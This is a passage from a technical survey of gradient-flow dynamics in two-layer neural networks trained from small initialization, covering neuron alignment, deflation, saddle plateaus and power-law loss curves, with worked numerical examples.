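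τ = ε·log(1/λ)/Dₘₐₓ

every output weight is still within a factor λ^(−2ε) of its starting size. Each neuron is either inactive on all inputs or aligned with an extremal vector D, up to an error of order λ^(ε‖D‖/Dₘₐₓ). The guarantee is therefore weaker for short extremal vectors.

The theorem leaves out neurons that start almost exactly opposite to the direction they are turning toward, since they can take arbitrarily long to turn. Saddle points of G cause a similar delay, and a separate version of the theorem covers them under stronger conditions. The threshold on λ does not depend on the number of neurons, but how it depends on n and d is unknown for general data. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) also treats general data sets, and Boursier and Flammarion note that its result is for smooth activations.

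There is at most one extremal vector per cone, and at most about nᵈ cones when n is large compared with d. In practice there are often far fewer extremal vectors, and most of the data sets for which theorists have worked out the full course of training have one or two. The main benefit of early alignment is that, with so few extremal vectors, a network with thousands of neurons can behave like a network with one or two and learn a simple function, even though it could represent a very complicated one.

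The same collapse can leave the network unable to fit its data. This happens in our three-point example, which meets the conditions of Boursier and Flammarion's second theorem. All the active positive neurons gather at 90 degrees and then act as a single neuron as they grow. The best fit with one neuron is the least-squares line, which gives 0.7 at all three inputs, where the targets are 1, 0.1 and 1. The loss therefore falls from 0.335 to 0.09 and stays there, regardless of the network's width or training time. Two neurons, σ(1.056x + 0.05) and σ(−1.056x + 0.05), would fit the points exactly.

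At this stage the errors y − f(x) are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. A positive neuron that was active only on the first or only on the third input could reduce them. Before training, the neurons covered every direction, but during the early alignment every positive neuron either joined the group or became inactive on all the inputs, so none is left in those directions. Negative neurons are still available, but checking each cone shows that adding one never lowers the loss.

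Boursier and Flammarion trained a network on a similar data set. The neurons had aligned by about step 3,000 and were growing by step 6,500. After two million steps, the network was still on the least-squares line.

This failure depends partly on the output weights keeping their signs. Output weights that start smaller than their hidden weights can change sign, which puts positive neurons back in the missing directions, and the network then fits all three points of this data set. A leaky ReLU, whose slope for negative inputs is small rather than zero, also helps, because some neurons turn so slowly that they stay spread out. Neither is a complete remedy. On a harder data set that needs eight neurons, a network with this unbalanced start still ended up equivalent to one with five. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that an intermediate initialization scale may be the best compromise in practice,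 but add that such scales are even harder to analyse.

### How the number of samples changes the directions

A network that cannot fit every training point may have an advantage when the labels are noisy. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) examines how the extremal vectors change as the training set grows.

With n random examples, D(w) differs from its population average by order √(d·log n/n), uniformly over all directions w. In 10 dimensions, ignoring constants, this is 0.26 for 1,000 examples and 0.03 for 100,000. There is also a proof that once n exceeds order d·log d, every extremal vector of the data is likely to lie close to an extremal vector of the population. Orthogonal data are the opposite extreme, with n ≤ d and about 2ⁿ extremal vectors.

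We can find the population's extremal vectors directly in two cases:

- **A ReLU teacher v with Gaussian inputs.** From the gradient formula for one student, D(w) = ((π − θ)/2π)·v + (sin θ/2π)·w̄, where θ is the angle between w and v. This points along w only when θ = 0, so the teacher's direction is the only one.
- **A linear teacher, y = ⟨β, x⟩ plus noise, with inputs that are symmetric about zero.** Exactly half of the average of xxᵀ comes from the active side of any neuron, so D(w) = ½Cβ for every w, with C now the population average. Positive neurons turn towards Cβ and negative ones towards −Cβ. These are the true directions ±β if the inputs have the same variance in every direction, or more generally if β is an eigenvector of C.

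More data therefore removes the directions that arise by chance in a particular sample, but not the effect of C. If the inputs are unevenly spread, a small neuron settles on the wrong direction even with unlimited data.

Boursier and Flammarion follow training to the end for a linear teacher with noise, under further conditions on the data. If n is at least of order d³ log d, a network of any width that starts from small weights ends close to the least-squares solution. Ignoring constants, this is about 2,300 examples in 10 dimensions and 4.6 million in 100. The trained network acts like one positive and one negative neuron, so it can represent a linear function but can't fit the noise in thousands of labels. Its training loss therefore stays above zero, while its error on new data is close to the best possible. They conjecture that the number of early directions is small whenever a small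 teacher network generates the labels.

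## Orthogonal target directions: many neurons, one feature each

Most targets contain several features, and a student network then has to divide them among its neurons. Ren and colleagues prove that it can do this when the target is

f(x) = a₁σ(⟨u₁, x⟩) + … + a_Pσ(⟨u_P, x⟩),

where the P directions have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another. We'll call each term a feature and a_p its strength. The strengths are positive and can differ widely. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and σ is an even function with information exponent 2I, where I is at least 2. The student network has n neurons, each computing r²σ(⟨w̄, x⟩), and they start in random directions with the same tiny norm. Everything trains at once under the square loss.

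### Two sources of interference

Take σ = h₄, so that I = 2, and let m_p be a student neuron's overlap with u_p. While all the students are tiny, the gradient formula in Ren and colleagues reduces to

d(m_p²)/dt = 8m_p²(a_p·m_p² − S), where S = a₁m₁⁴ + … + a_Pm_P⁴.

Every feature affects every overlap through S, because a unit vector can only gain overlap with one direction by losing it elsewhere. But S is the same for all the overlaps, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

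d log(m_p²/m_q²)/dt = 8(a_p·m_p² − a_q·m_q²).

The student's score for feature p is defined as a_p·m_p². Of two features, the one with the higher score extends its lead during training. A student that trains alone therefore aligns with the feature for which its starting score is highest. For general I, the score is a_p·m_p^(2I−2).

The other students interfere as well. Suppose that another student has grown to norm r and has overlap c with ours. Its output adds

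−4r²c³(⟨w̄′, u_p⟩ − c·m_p)

to the rate of change of m_p, where w̄′ is its direction. If it points exactly along u₁, then c = m₁, and this term has the same form as the pull of feature 1 but the opposite sign. The strength of feature 1 is in effect reduced from a₁ to a₁ − r². Once r² reaches a₁, the feature has disappeared from the gradient of every other student. This is called deflation, after a method of decomposing tensors that finds one component, subtracts it and repeats.

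The subtraction affects a single feature only if the grown student has already aligned with that feature. If the student pointed halfway between u₁ and u₂ with r² = ½, it would add about −½(m₁ + m₂)³ to the rate of change of m₁. This term is comparable in size to the signal 4a₁m₁³ and mixes the two features, so the scores would no longer predict which feature each of the other students turns toward.

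### Greedy pairing, with three features

If every student neuron changes direction before its norm grows, we can predict the outcome from the initial scores. We pair the neuron and feature with the highest score, remove both from the table, and repeat with those that remain. Ren and colleagues call this greedy maximum selection.

For example, suppose there are three features with strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.25, four students, 1,000 dimensions and a starting norm of 0.001. We chose the starting overlaps below for illustration. Each entry gives the squared overlap and then the score, both multiplied by 1,000.

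| Student | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, score 4 | 1, score 0.5 | 0.5, score 0.125 |
| B | 3, score 3 | 5, score 2.5 | 1, score 0.25 |
| C | 1, score 1 | 0.8, score 0.4 | 6, score 1.5 |
| D | 0.5, score 0.5 | 2, score 1 | 1, score 0.25 |

The procedure pairs A with feature 1, B with feature 2 and C with feature 3, and leaves D unused. A student's search should last about 1/8 divided by its score. Solving the equations approximately gives these times, with the usual thresholds of 0.99 for the overlap and half the target norm √a_p:

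| Pair | Predicted search | Turning time | Growing time | Loss after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, feature 1 | 31 | 32.3 | 35.0 | 0.156 |
| B, feature 2 | 50 | 52.4 | 57.4 | 0.031 |
| C, feature 3 | 83 | 87.4 | 96.8 | 0 |

The loss starts at 0.656 and falls in three steps of ½a_p². Student D's squared norm grows by only about 0.1%.

Deflation changes which feature student B learns. B's highest starting score is for feature 1, and if it trained alone, it would turn toward that feature at around time 42. But student A fits feature 1 at around time 35, when B's squared overlap with each of the first two features is still below 0.02. The pull of feature 1 then vanishes, so B turns toward feature 2.

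This only works if A grows soon enough after turning. With a starting norm of 10⁻¹⁵, A would not reach full size until around time 49. By then B would also have turned to feature 1, and B's overlap with feature 2 would be too small to recover in any reasonable time. D would have to learn feature 2 instead, after a search of about 125 time units. So a smaller initialization is not always better when there are several features. The proof requires growth to take only a small fraction of the search time, which holds in high dimensions if the starting norm is a fixed power of 1/d.

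Deflation also greatly reduces the number of students needed. Suppose that one of 100 features is five times weaker than the others. Without deflation, a student finds the weak feature only if its squared overlap with that feature is at least five times its largest squared overlap with any other. The chance of this is roughly 100⁻⁵, so we would need about 10¹⁰ students. Ren and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, based on a correlation loss, in which the required width grows exponentially in the inverse of the smallest strength. With deflation, order P log P students are enough, or about 460 here, ignoring constants.

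### Large only if aligned

The proof has to show that students never grow while pointing between features. Its central assumption, Induction Hypothesis C.2(a), is:

*At any time, if a student's norm is at least σ₁, then it is one of the selected students, and its squared overlap with its own feature is at least 1 − ε̄.*

Here ε̄ is a small tolerance. The threshold σ₁ is larger than the starting norm σ₀ but still negligible compared with the target.

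This is the formal statement that direction settles before norm. Equivalently, a student whose direction is not yet within the tolerance has a norm below σ₁. This holds for every student throughout training, even while other students are growing.

As with a single neuron, the norm can grow only by a bounded factor during the turn, however long the search lasts. For σ = h₄, Ren and colleagues obtain

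σ₁² = 2e⁵·σ₀²/ε̄⁴.

With ε̄ = 0.01, this bound allows the squared norm to grow by a factor of 3 × 10¹⁰. The exact relation for a single student, (1 − m²)·r⁴ = constant, gives a factor of 10. The theorem still holds with the loose bound because we can choose σ₀ small enough to make σ₁ negligible, but the looseness is one reason the theorem requires such a small σ₀.

The hypothesis lets us control the interactions between students. Under it, every other student is either tiny or almost exactly aligned with a target direction. The tiny ones together contribute at most order n·σ₁², and the aligned ones only reduce the strengths of features, as A does in the example. If a half-turned student could be large, mixed terms like (m₁ + m₂)³ would appear. Each overlap would then depend on many others, and the starting scores would not determine the pairing.

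The bound on the norms and the equation for the overlaps depend on each other, so the proof uses induction over time to avoid circularity. The hypotheses hold at the start, and the lemmas show that, while they hold, the quantities involved stay within the required limits. There is therefore no first moment at which a hypothesis could fail.

A second hypothesis is that every overlap outside the selected pairs stays small, with its square below d^(−(1−γ)) for a small constant γ. This bound also explains why unused students stay tiny. Their squared norm grows at a rate of at most order d^(−(1−γ)I), which multiplies it by at most e over the whole run.

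The proof needs gaps between the starting scores to keep the other overlaps small. If a student's score for a feature is a fraction δ below the highest, its squared overlap with that feature grows by a factor of about 1/δ by the time the highest-scoring student has turned. In the example, B's score for feature 1 is a quarter below A's, so B's squared overlap grows about fourfold while A is turning, and somewhat more before A's norm has grown. With many students and features, some gaps will be tiny, so d must be large enough that a squared overlap of order 1/d stays small after growing by a factor of 1/δ.

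The resulting condition on the dimension is extreme. The theorem uses a gap Δ of order

δ_P/(n·P·max(n, P)),

where δ_P is the allowed probability of failure, and requires d to be at least of order Δ⁻⁸. For 10 features, 100 students and a failure probability of 0.1, Δ is about 10⁻⁶ if we ignore constants, so d would have to be above 10⁴⁸. Like the conditions in the ReLU theorems, this one is no guide to practice.

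### The main theorem and its time resolution

Theorem 2.1 carries the result over to online SGD. Number the selected students so that student p learns feature p, and let m_p now be its starting overlap with that feature. With step size η, define the critical time, in steps, as

T_p = 1/[4I(I − 1)·c²·a_p·η·m_p^(2I−2)],

where c is the coefficient of h₂ᵢ in σ (the Hermite polynomial of degree 2I). For h₄, this is 1/(8a_p·η·m_p²), the search time from the example divided by the step size. With high probability, the following hold up to the end of the last selected student's transition:

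- Before time (1 − Δ/256)·T_p, student p's squared overlap with its feature is at most 1/√d, and its squared norm is below a high negative power of d.
- From time (1 + Δ/4)·T_p onwards, its squared overlap is within a small error of 1, and its squared norm is within a small error of a_p.
- The unused students stay small throughout.

Since a typical starting overlap is about 1/√d, T_p is of order d^(I−1)/(a_p·η), up to logarithms. (Several formulas in the appendix have d^(I−1) in the denominator, which is a misprint.) Learning every feature takes on the order of d^(2I−1)/a_min² examples, times a power of P, where a_min is the smallest strength. The power of d is the same as for a single feature.

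The theorem does not describe the short window around T_p, where the overlap and the norm both change, so the evidence for the order in which they change comes from the proof.

In the three-feature example, the gap between turning and growing is 8 to 10% of the growing time. Raising the dimension to a million, with the same starting norm and the same entries in the first table, would shrink the gap for student A to about 0.01%. Relative to the growing time, the gap is not noticeably wider for weak features than for strong ones, because the search and the growth both slow down in proportion to 1/a_p.

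Extra students shorten the search. With 1,000 of them, the student best aligned with a given feature typically has a squared overlap of about 11/d with it. For a feature of strength 1 in 1,000 dimensions, that student's search takes about 11 time units, compared with a median of about 275 for a single random student.

### How sudden drops add up to a smooth curve

The three steps in the example are easy to tell apart. Ren and colleagues show that with many features of decreasing strength, the steps merge into a smooth power-law curve, like the loss curves of large neural networks.

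Suppose that a_p = p^(−β) with β above ½, and that all the selected students start with the same overlap. If the first feature takes time τ, feature p takes τ·p^β. By time t, the network has therefore learned about

p = (t/τ)^(1/β)

features. The remaining loss is half the sum of q^(−2β) over all later features q. Replacing the sum by an integral gives

loss ≈ p^(1−2β)/[2(2β − 1)],

which is proportional to t^(−(2β−1)/β). For β = 0.8, the exponent is −0.75, so training for ten times as long reduces the loss by a factor of 5.6.

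For the same β, learning feature p removes a fraction of about 0.6/p of the remaining loss. The first feature removes 44% of the total (not 60%, because the integral is inaccurate for so early a term), and the hundredth removes only 0.6% of what is left. The loss still falls in steps, but the later ones are too small to see. The random starting overlaps shift the time at which each feature is learned, but Ren and colleagues prove that the power law still holds up to constant factors.

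The network's width limits how low the loss can go. Up to logarithmic factors, n student neurons learn the n strongest features, which leaves a loss of order n^(1−2β). If training n neurons for time t takes nt units of computation, the best width for a total computation C grows like C^(1/(1+β)), and the loss then falls like C^((1−2β)/(1+β)). For β = 0.8, the loss falls like C^(−1/3).

The returns from more data are smaller. A weaker feature takes longer to learn and also needs a smaller step size to control the noise, so the number of examples it requires grows like 1/a_p². If we choose the step size to suit the number of examples N, the loss falls like N^(−(2β−1)/(2β)), or N^(−0.375) for β = 0.8. Ten times as many examples reduce the loss by a factor of only 2.4. This step size is too large for the features the run will not reach, but the proof shows that the corresponding overlaps stay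 small.

Ren and colleagues tested the prediction with 2,048 dimensions, 1,024 features, β = 0.8 and the activation h₄. They ran gradient descent on the population loss for students of various widths. The loss curves had a smooth power-law section followed by a plateau, and the best loss for a given amount of computation fell slightly faster than the predicted power of −⅓. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the finite number of features. This is plausible because, once 100 features have been learned, the remaining loss is about a quarter lower with 1,024 features than with infinitely many.

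The experiment goes beyond the theorem, which holds only when the number of features grows as at most a small power of d. But the loss curves don't show whether direction settled before norm. The power law follows from when the features are learned, and would be the same if each student turned and grew at the same time.

### Related results with a free or fixed norm

The idea of automatic deflation comes from work on tensors. For σ = h₄, the population loss is half the squared distance between two fourth-order tensors, one built from the features and one from the students. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Understanding Deflation Process in Over-parametrized Tensor Decomposition* that a slightly modified gradient flow recovers all the components of such a tensor when they are orthogonal, by a process similar to deflation. In experiments, training often fits the larger components first.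 As in the network of Ren and colleagues, the norms are free and control the size of each component. However, the algorithm re-initializes components during training, which ordinary network training does not do. Among other things, the 2025 proof removes this step.

*Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) credits this earlier work with discovering that tensor models learn their components in sequence. It adds a description of the whole path of gradient flow as a random matching, with an explicit formula for the loss in large systems.

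Ren and Lee (2025), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models*, also start from orthogonal features, but theirs all have the same strength, and the activation contains an h₂ term as well as a term of higher degree L. The h₂ terms add up to

(‖projection of x onto the target subspace‖² − P)/√2,

where the target subspace is the one spanned by all the feature directions. This sum would be the same for any other set of perpendicular directions in that subspace. The second-order signal can therefore lead a student into the subspace but cannot help it choose a feature.

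The students therefore turn in two stages. In the first, the share of a student's squared length inside the subspace grows from about P/d to a constant in time of order log(d/P), while the ratios between its overlaps with the individual features hardly change. In the second, the higher-order signal makes the largest overlap outgrow the others until the student aligns with that feature. This stage starts from a squared overlap of about 1/P instead of 1/d, so it takes time of order P^(L/2−1) instead of d^(L/2−1). Online SGD needs about d·P^(L−1) examples in total, compared with P·d^(L−1) without the second-order signal. For d = 10,000, P = 100 and L = 4, ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs 10¹⁰ examples instead of 10¹⁴.

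Ren and Lee keep every student neuron at length 1 and train the directions with a correlation loss while the output weights stay fixed. They then fit the output weights with a separate regression. Because the norm is fixed, their theorem cannot show that direction is learned before norm. There is also no deflation, since the students do not interact. If the features had unequal strengths, the second-order signal would pull every student towards the strongest one.

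We can estimate what would happen if the norm were free, using the activation h₂ + h₄, a single tiny student, 1,000 features of strength 1 and a much larger input dimension. Once the student is inside the subspace, its output agrees with the h₂ part of the target whichever way it points there, so its squared norm grows at least as fast as e^(4t) while it is small. A typical student's largest squared overlap at that point is about 0.011, and aligning with a single feature then takes at least 11 more time units, long enough for the squared norm to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁹. A student with a starting norm of 0.001 would therefore settle into the subspace before its norm settled, but would pass half its target norm long before it aligned with a single feature.

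## Overlapping target directions: neurons settle on an average first

An h₂ signal leads a student into the target subspace without favouring any direction inside it, but a linear term in the activation does favour one. If the target is σ(⟨u₁, x⟩) + … + σ(⟨uₖ, x⟩) and σ has first Hermite coefficient c₁, the average of y·x is c₁(u₁ + … + uₖ). A tiny student that starts nearly perpendicular to every feature therefore turns towards the sum of the features rather than towards any one of them. If the features are perpendicular, the direction of the sum has an overlap of only 1/√k with each, or 0.1 for 100 features.

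With the orthogonal features of Ren and colleagues, neurons do not settle on an average first, because the activation is even and has no linear term. But if the features overlap enough, neurons can still be drawn to an average without a linear term.

### Two ReLU teachers

The smallest case with a linear term is the two-student, two-teacher ReLU model of Li and colleagues. The teachers v₁ and v₂ have norm 1, and the angle α between them is at most 90 degrees. All output weights are 1, and the students follow gradient flow on the population square loss.

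Let v̄ be the unit vector along the bisector v₁ + v₂ and v_Δ the unit vector along the difference v₁ − v₂. Swapping the teachers reverses v_Δ but doesn't change the target, so the target is an even function of ⟨v_Δ, x⟩, with no linear term. The first-order signal therefore points along v̄, and the difference between the teachers only appears at second order. This relies on the teachers having equal output weights. With weights 2 and 1, the first-order signal would point along 2v₁ + v₂, which favours v₁.

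Li and colleagues prove that, among all unit vectors, the bisector has the highest correlation with the target. This remains true for teachers up to about 127.5 degrees apart. It also holds for the average of any number of ReLU teachers if every pair is separated by the same angle, up to 90 degrees. Minimizing the correlation loss at a fixed norm would therefore align every student with the average direction, however many students there are.

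### Turning to the bisector, then growing

Let θ₁₁ and θ₁₂ be the angles from student 1 to the two teachers, γ the angle between the students, and r₁ and r₂ the students' norms. The general polar equations become

dw̄₁/dt = (1/(2πr₁)) × the part of [(π − θ₁₁)v₁ + (π − θ₁₂)v₂ − (π − γ)w₂] perpendicular to w̄₁,

dr₁/dt = ½[g(θ₁₁) + g(θ₁₂) − r₁ − g(γ)r₂],

where g is the function from the one-neuron calculation. Student 2 follows the same equations with the roles exchanged.

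While the students are tiny, the term in w₂ is negligible. The teacher terms increase the overlap with the bisector unless the student points exactly along it or opposite to it. Because of the factor 1/r₁, alignment takes time proportional to the starting norm.

Once both students lie along the bisector, θ₁₁ and θ₁₂ are α/2 and γ is 0, so

d(r₁ + r₂)/dt = 2g(α/2) − (r₁ + r₂) and d(r₁ − r₂)/dt = 0.

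The difference between the norms stays at its tiny starting value, while their sum approaches 2g(α/2). Each norm therefore approaches

r_s = g(α/2) = [(π − α/2)cos(α/2) + sin(α/2)]/π.

For perpendicular teachers, r_s is 0.755. The saddle is the point where both students equal r_s·v̄. At that point, each student has about 76% of its final norm but is still 45 degrees from each teacher.

### Why the students separate only after they have grown

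We can see what breaks the tie by placing the students in the teachers' plane, at a small angle ψ on either side of the bisector, each with norm r. To first order in ψ, the direction equation becomes

dψ/dt = (1 − r_c/r)·ψ, where r_c = [(π − α/2)cos(α/2) − sin(α/2)]/π.

The 1 comes from the other student. Two students on the bisector produce too much output for some inputs and too little for others, and moving apart reduces this error. The resulting push on each student is proportional to the other's norm. A student's turning speed is this push divided by its own norm, so the norms cancel and the students separate at a rate that doesn't depend on r. The term r_c/r comes from the teachers, which pull both students towards the bisector. This pull has a fixed strength, so it turns a long vector more slowly than a short one.

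The students therefore turn toward each other while r is below r_c and turn apart once r is above it. For perpendicular teachers, r_c is 0.305, and students that start very small pass this value after about half a unit of time. Norm growth lets the directions finish converging, because students that stayed small would stay on the bisector.

Setting r = r_s gives the rate at which the students leave the saddle,

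μ = 2 sin(α/2)/(πr_s).

Li and colleagues obtain the same rate from the curvature of the loss at the saddle. The table gives values for several angles.

| Angle between teachers | r_c | Norm at the saddle | Escape rate μ | Share of the initial loss left at the saddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 13% |
| 60° | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 3.6% |
| 30° | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.4% |
| 10° | 0.94 | 0.996 | 0.056 | 0.014% |

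The smaller the angle between the teachers, the closer the students come to their full norm before separating, and the more slowly they separate. However, when the angle is below about 16 degrees, the bisector has an overlap of more than 0.99 with both teachers. If we count an overlap of 0.99 as settled, direction settles before norm even when we measure it against the teachers.

### Perpendicular teachers in numbers

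Suppose that the teachers are perpendicular, the input has 1,000 dimensions, and each student starts with norm 0.0001. Suppose also that the students' coordinates along v_Δ have opposite signs and a typical size, which is 1/√d times the norm. Integrating the equations approximately gives:

| Time | Norm | Angle to the bisector | Angle to own teacher | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 90° | 90° | 0.659 |
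| 0.004 | 0.003 | 8° | 46° | 0.654 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | under 1° | 45° | 0.154 |
| 3.2 | 0.73 | under 1° | 44° | 0.089 |
| 7.3 | 0.76 | 6° | 39° | 0.085 |
| 10.3 | 0.80 | 21° | 24° | 0.054 |
| 13.3 | 0.90 | 37° | 8° | 0.011 |

With the usual thresholds, the turning time is 0.004 relative to the bisector and 13.3 relative to the student's own teacher. The growing time, 1.1, falls between them. The loss falls by about 87% before the students separate noticeably, so a low loss doesn't mean that the network has found the features.

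For a single ReLU teacher, a smaller starting norm makes the direction settle further ahead of the norm. With overlapping teachers, this holds only for settling on the bisector. Dividing the starting norm by ten makes the students reach the bisector ten times sooner and hardly changes how long their norms take to grow. But they reach their teachers about 1.6 time units later, because they are closer to the bisector when they begin to separate.

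### How long the split takes

Let r_init be the average of the two starting norms and a_init the distance between the students' starting coordinates along v_Δ. Li and colleagues define the escape time T as the first time at which the students' combined distance from the bisector axis reaches a small fixed value ε. They prove that

T = (1/μ)·log(r_init^μ/a_init), up to a bounded error.

The bound on the error depends on α and ε but not on the dimension.

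The linear equations explain this formula. As the norm grows from r_init to r_s, the distance between the students along v_Δ grows in proportion to r^μ. When the students reach the saddle, this distance is therefore about a_init/r_init^μ. It then grows like e^(μt), and T is the time it takes to reach a fixed size.

The theorem needs several conditions on the start:

- The two norms are within a constant factor of each other.
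- Both students have positive coordinates along the bisector.
- Their coordinates along v_Δ have opposite signs, and a_init is at least of order r_init/√d.
- The product r_init·√d, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is small.

The last condition limits how far the students separate outside the teachers' plane. Students can also leave the saddle by separating in one of these outside directions, but only at rate μ/2, half the rate inside the plane. In high dimensions, however, nearly all of the initial difference between the students lies outside the plane. Based on the two growth rates, we estimate that the separation outside the plane is of order √(r_init·√d) by the time the students separate inside it, so it is negligible only if r_init·√d is small.

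For Gaussian starting weights with standard deviation σ, r_init is about σ√d and a_init is typically of order σ. The escape time is then

T = (1/μ − 1)·log(1/σ) + ½·log d, up to a bounded error.

The coefficient of log d is ½ for every angle between the teachers, so multiplying the dimension by 100 adds about 2.3 time units. The sign conditions alone hold for one random start in eight, so Li and colleagues claim the result with constant probability rather than high probability. Proving a version that covers most random starts is still an open problem.

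Their simulations suggest that the formula holds more widely. They used ordinary random starts with σ = 0.0001 and averaged five runs for each dimension and angle. The escape time, when the students separate, grew roughly linearly with log d, with fitted slopes from 0.48 to 0.55. The time from escape to convergence barely changed with the dimension.

A separate theorem shows that, for almost every pair of starting vectors of any size, gradient flow converges to one student on each teacher. The proof uses a complete list of the points where the gradient vanishes and both students are non-zero. Each is either a perfect solution or a saddle with a direction of descent, and the saddles can trap the students permanently only from a set of starts with probability zero. The theorem does not require small initialization or sign conditions, but it gives no convergence time and does not show that the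 students pass near the bisector.

### Overlapping features without a linear term

Şimşek and colleagues remove the linear term and ask how much the target directions must overlap for an average of them to attract the students. Their target is a sum of k features with the same activation, and they train students of norm 1 with the correlation loss.

When the features are perpendicular, each student turns to the nearest one. The proof assumes that all the starting overlaps are positive and tracks the difference between the largest overlap and each of the others. This difference never shrinks, and the only stationary direction where that overlap is still strictly the largest is the corresponding feature. A random student is equally likely to start nearest to any of the k features, so about k·log k students are enough to cover all k.

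The picture changes when every pair of features has the same overlap β > 0. The average direction is always stationary, but its stability depends on β. For the single Hermite term hₚ, a student's correlation with the target is the sum of its overlaps with the features, each raised to the power p. Let q be the overlap of the average direction with each feature, so that kq² = 1 + (k − 1)β. If the student moves away from the average by a small angle δ, within the span of the features, its correlation changes by

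(p/2)·qᵖ⁻²·δ²·[(p − 1)(1 − β) − (1 + (k − 1)β)].

The positive part comes from overlaps that have become unequal, which raises a sum of high powers. The negative part comes from losing some overlap with all the features at once. The average becomes a minimum of the correlation loss when the negative part is larger, which happens when

β > c/(c + k), with c = p − 2.

For two features, the threshold is 1/3 for h₃ (an angle of about 71 degrees) and 1/2 for h₄ (60 degrees). With 100 features and h₄, it is 0.02, so even features that are almost perpendicular can be too close together. Şimşek and colleagues prove that when the activation contains several Hermite terms, the average is a saddle below the threshold for the lowest degree and a minimum above the threshold for the highest.

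A minimum may not attract every student. In the simulations with two features, the student's final direction switched abruptly from the nearest feature to the average, at an overlap slightly different from the calculated threshold. With the overlap fixed at 0.2 or 0.3, the student also ended up on the average as the number of features increased from 1 to 20.

### What the square loss adds

The correlation loss contains no interaction between students, so nothing can separate them once they have settled on a stable average. The square loss includes this interaction, and Şimşek and colleagues illustrate its effect with two perpendicular features and ten students, all of which start closer to the first feature than to the second. The students never reached the second feature with the correlation loss, but with the square loss, repulsion between them pushed some towards it.

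We can calculate whether repulsion also overcomes a stable average. Take two h₄ features of strength 1 at an angle α, and two students that compute r²h₄(⟨w̄, x⟩) and lie at a small angle ψ on either side of the average. Writing C = cos²(α/2) and S = sin²(α/2), gradient flow on the square loss gives

dψ/dt = 8[r² − C(C − 3S)]·ψ.

If the features are less than 60 degrees apart, C(C − 3S) is positive and small students move toward each other, in agreement with the threshold of 1/2. But two students pointing in the average direction grow until r² = C², which is always larger than C(C − 3S), and then separate at rate 24CS = 6 sin²α.

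For features 45 degrees apart, the angle between the students shrinks until their norm reaches 0.59, and the saddle is at a norm of 0.85. The average is a minimum for students of fixed norm under the correlation loss, but a saddle when the norms can grow under the square loss. As with the ReLU students, the directions cannot reach the features until the norms have grown.

### Plateaus in other networks

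Saad and Solla (1995) described this kind of plateau in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*. They studied K students and K perpendicular teachers of norm 1, with fixed output weights and an S-shaped activation (erf). In high dimensions, they reduced online SGD to a few differential equations for the norms and inner products of the weight vectors. With three students, every student vector soon had nearly the same inner product with every teacher, and the error plateaued until small initial differences grew large enough to separate the students.

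These students started with squared norms drawn at random between 0 and 0.5, which is not small, so the plateau doesn't depend on small initialization. It comes from a symmetric saddle, which the students can also approach from ordinary norms.

At small step sizes, each student's squared norm on this plateau is 1/(2K − 1). For K = 3, this gives a norm of 0.45 and an overlap of 0.58 with every teacher, so more than half of the norm's growth is still to come. Saad and Solla found that the students' overlaps with different teachers separate first and the norms grow later, so direction and norm finish closer together here than in the two-ReLU example.

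The number of features has a similar effect on ReLU networks. If K students collapse onto the average of K perpendicular teachers, the norm equation gives each student a norm of g(θ), where cos θ = 1/√K. The norm is 0.76 for two teachers, 0.66 for three and 0.49 for ten, and it approaches 0.32 as K grows. With many perpendicular features, a student therefore gains most of its norm after it leaves the average.

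Correlated teachers also slow training in networks with S-shaped activations. In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada (2002) found that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry as the teachers become more correlated. Natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to how strongly the weights affect the network's output, has no plateau in the limit of small learning rates, whatever the correlation.

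In wider networks, student neurons that leave the average may not each align with a different teacher neuron straight away. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) describes cases in which several students first align with the same teacher. These students have begun to specialize, but some still have to change teachers before the networks match. The relative scale of the two layers can also matter. In Wang's two-teacher experiments, changing this scale altered which feature a student learned.

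ReLU students do not always start by averaging. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) studies a target made up of separate clusters, with hidden weights that start tiny and output weights that start at zero. In this setting, every direction that mixes clusters and correlates positively with the target is unstable, so neurons specialize in a single cluster early in training, while they are still small. Each random neuron is equally likely to specialize in any cluster, and a wide enough network covers them all.

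## Features learned one after another

When one student fits an orthogonal feature, the loss levels off, and the students that are still small respond only to the residual. While the large neurons stay still, the residual hardly changes, so the small-weight equation holds again:

dw/dt = ∇N(w), where N(w) is now the average of (residual)·φ(w; x).

A small neuron can therefore turn again, towards whatever the network has not yet fitted, and then grow. Theorists have proved parts of this cycle for broad classes of networks and the whole cycle for a few special ones.

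### What the theorems near zero guarantee

The most general results treat all the weights of a network as one vector w, which starts at δ times a fixed unit vector. Kumar and Haupt extend the neural correlation function from the labels to any list z of n numbers, one per training example:

N_z(w) = z₁f(x₁; w) + … + zₙf(xₙ; w).

At the start of training, z is the list of labels y. A Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point is a unit vector at which the tangential gradient of N_z is zero, so gradient flow on N_z changes its length but not its direction. A KKT point can be a maximum, a minimum or a saddle of N_z on the unit sphere. The extremal vectors of a ReLU network are the KKT points of a single neuron.

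The theorem for homogeneity degree 2 covers the square and logistic losses and any finite data set. Let β be the greatest length that the list of n outputs can have when w has length 1, and let B be the larger of 2‖y‖ and ‖y‖ + β. For any small ε there is a constant C such that, if δ is small enough,

‖w(t)‖ ≤ √C·δ up to time T = ln(C)/(4βB).

At time T, one of two things is true:

- The norm is at least ηδ, and the overlap of w with a KKT point where N_y ≥ 0 is at least 1 − (1 + 3/(2η))ε.
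- The norm is at most 2εδ, so the weights have shrunk almost to zero.

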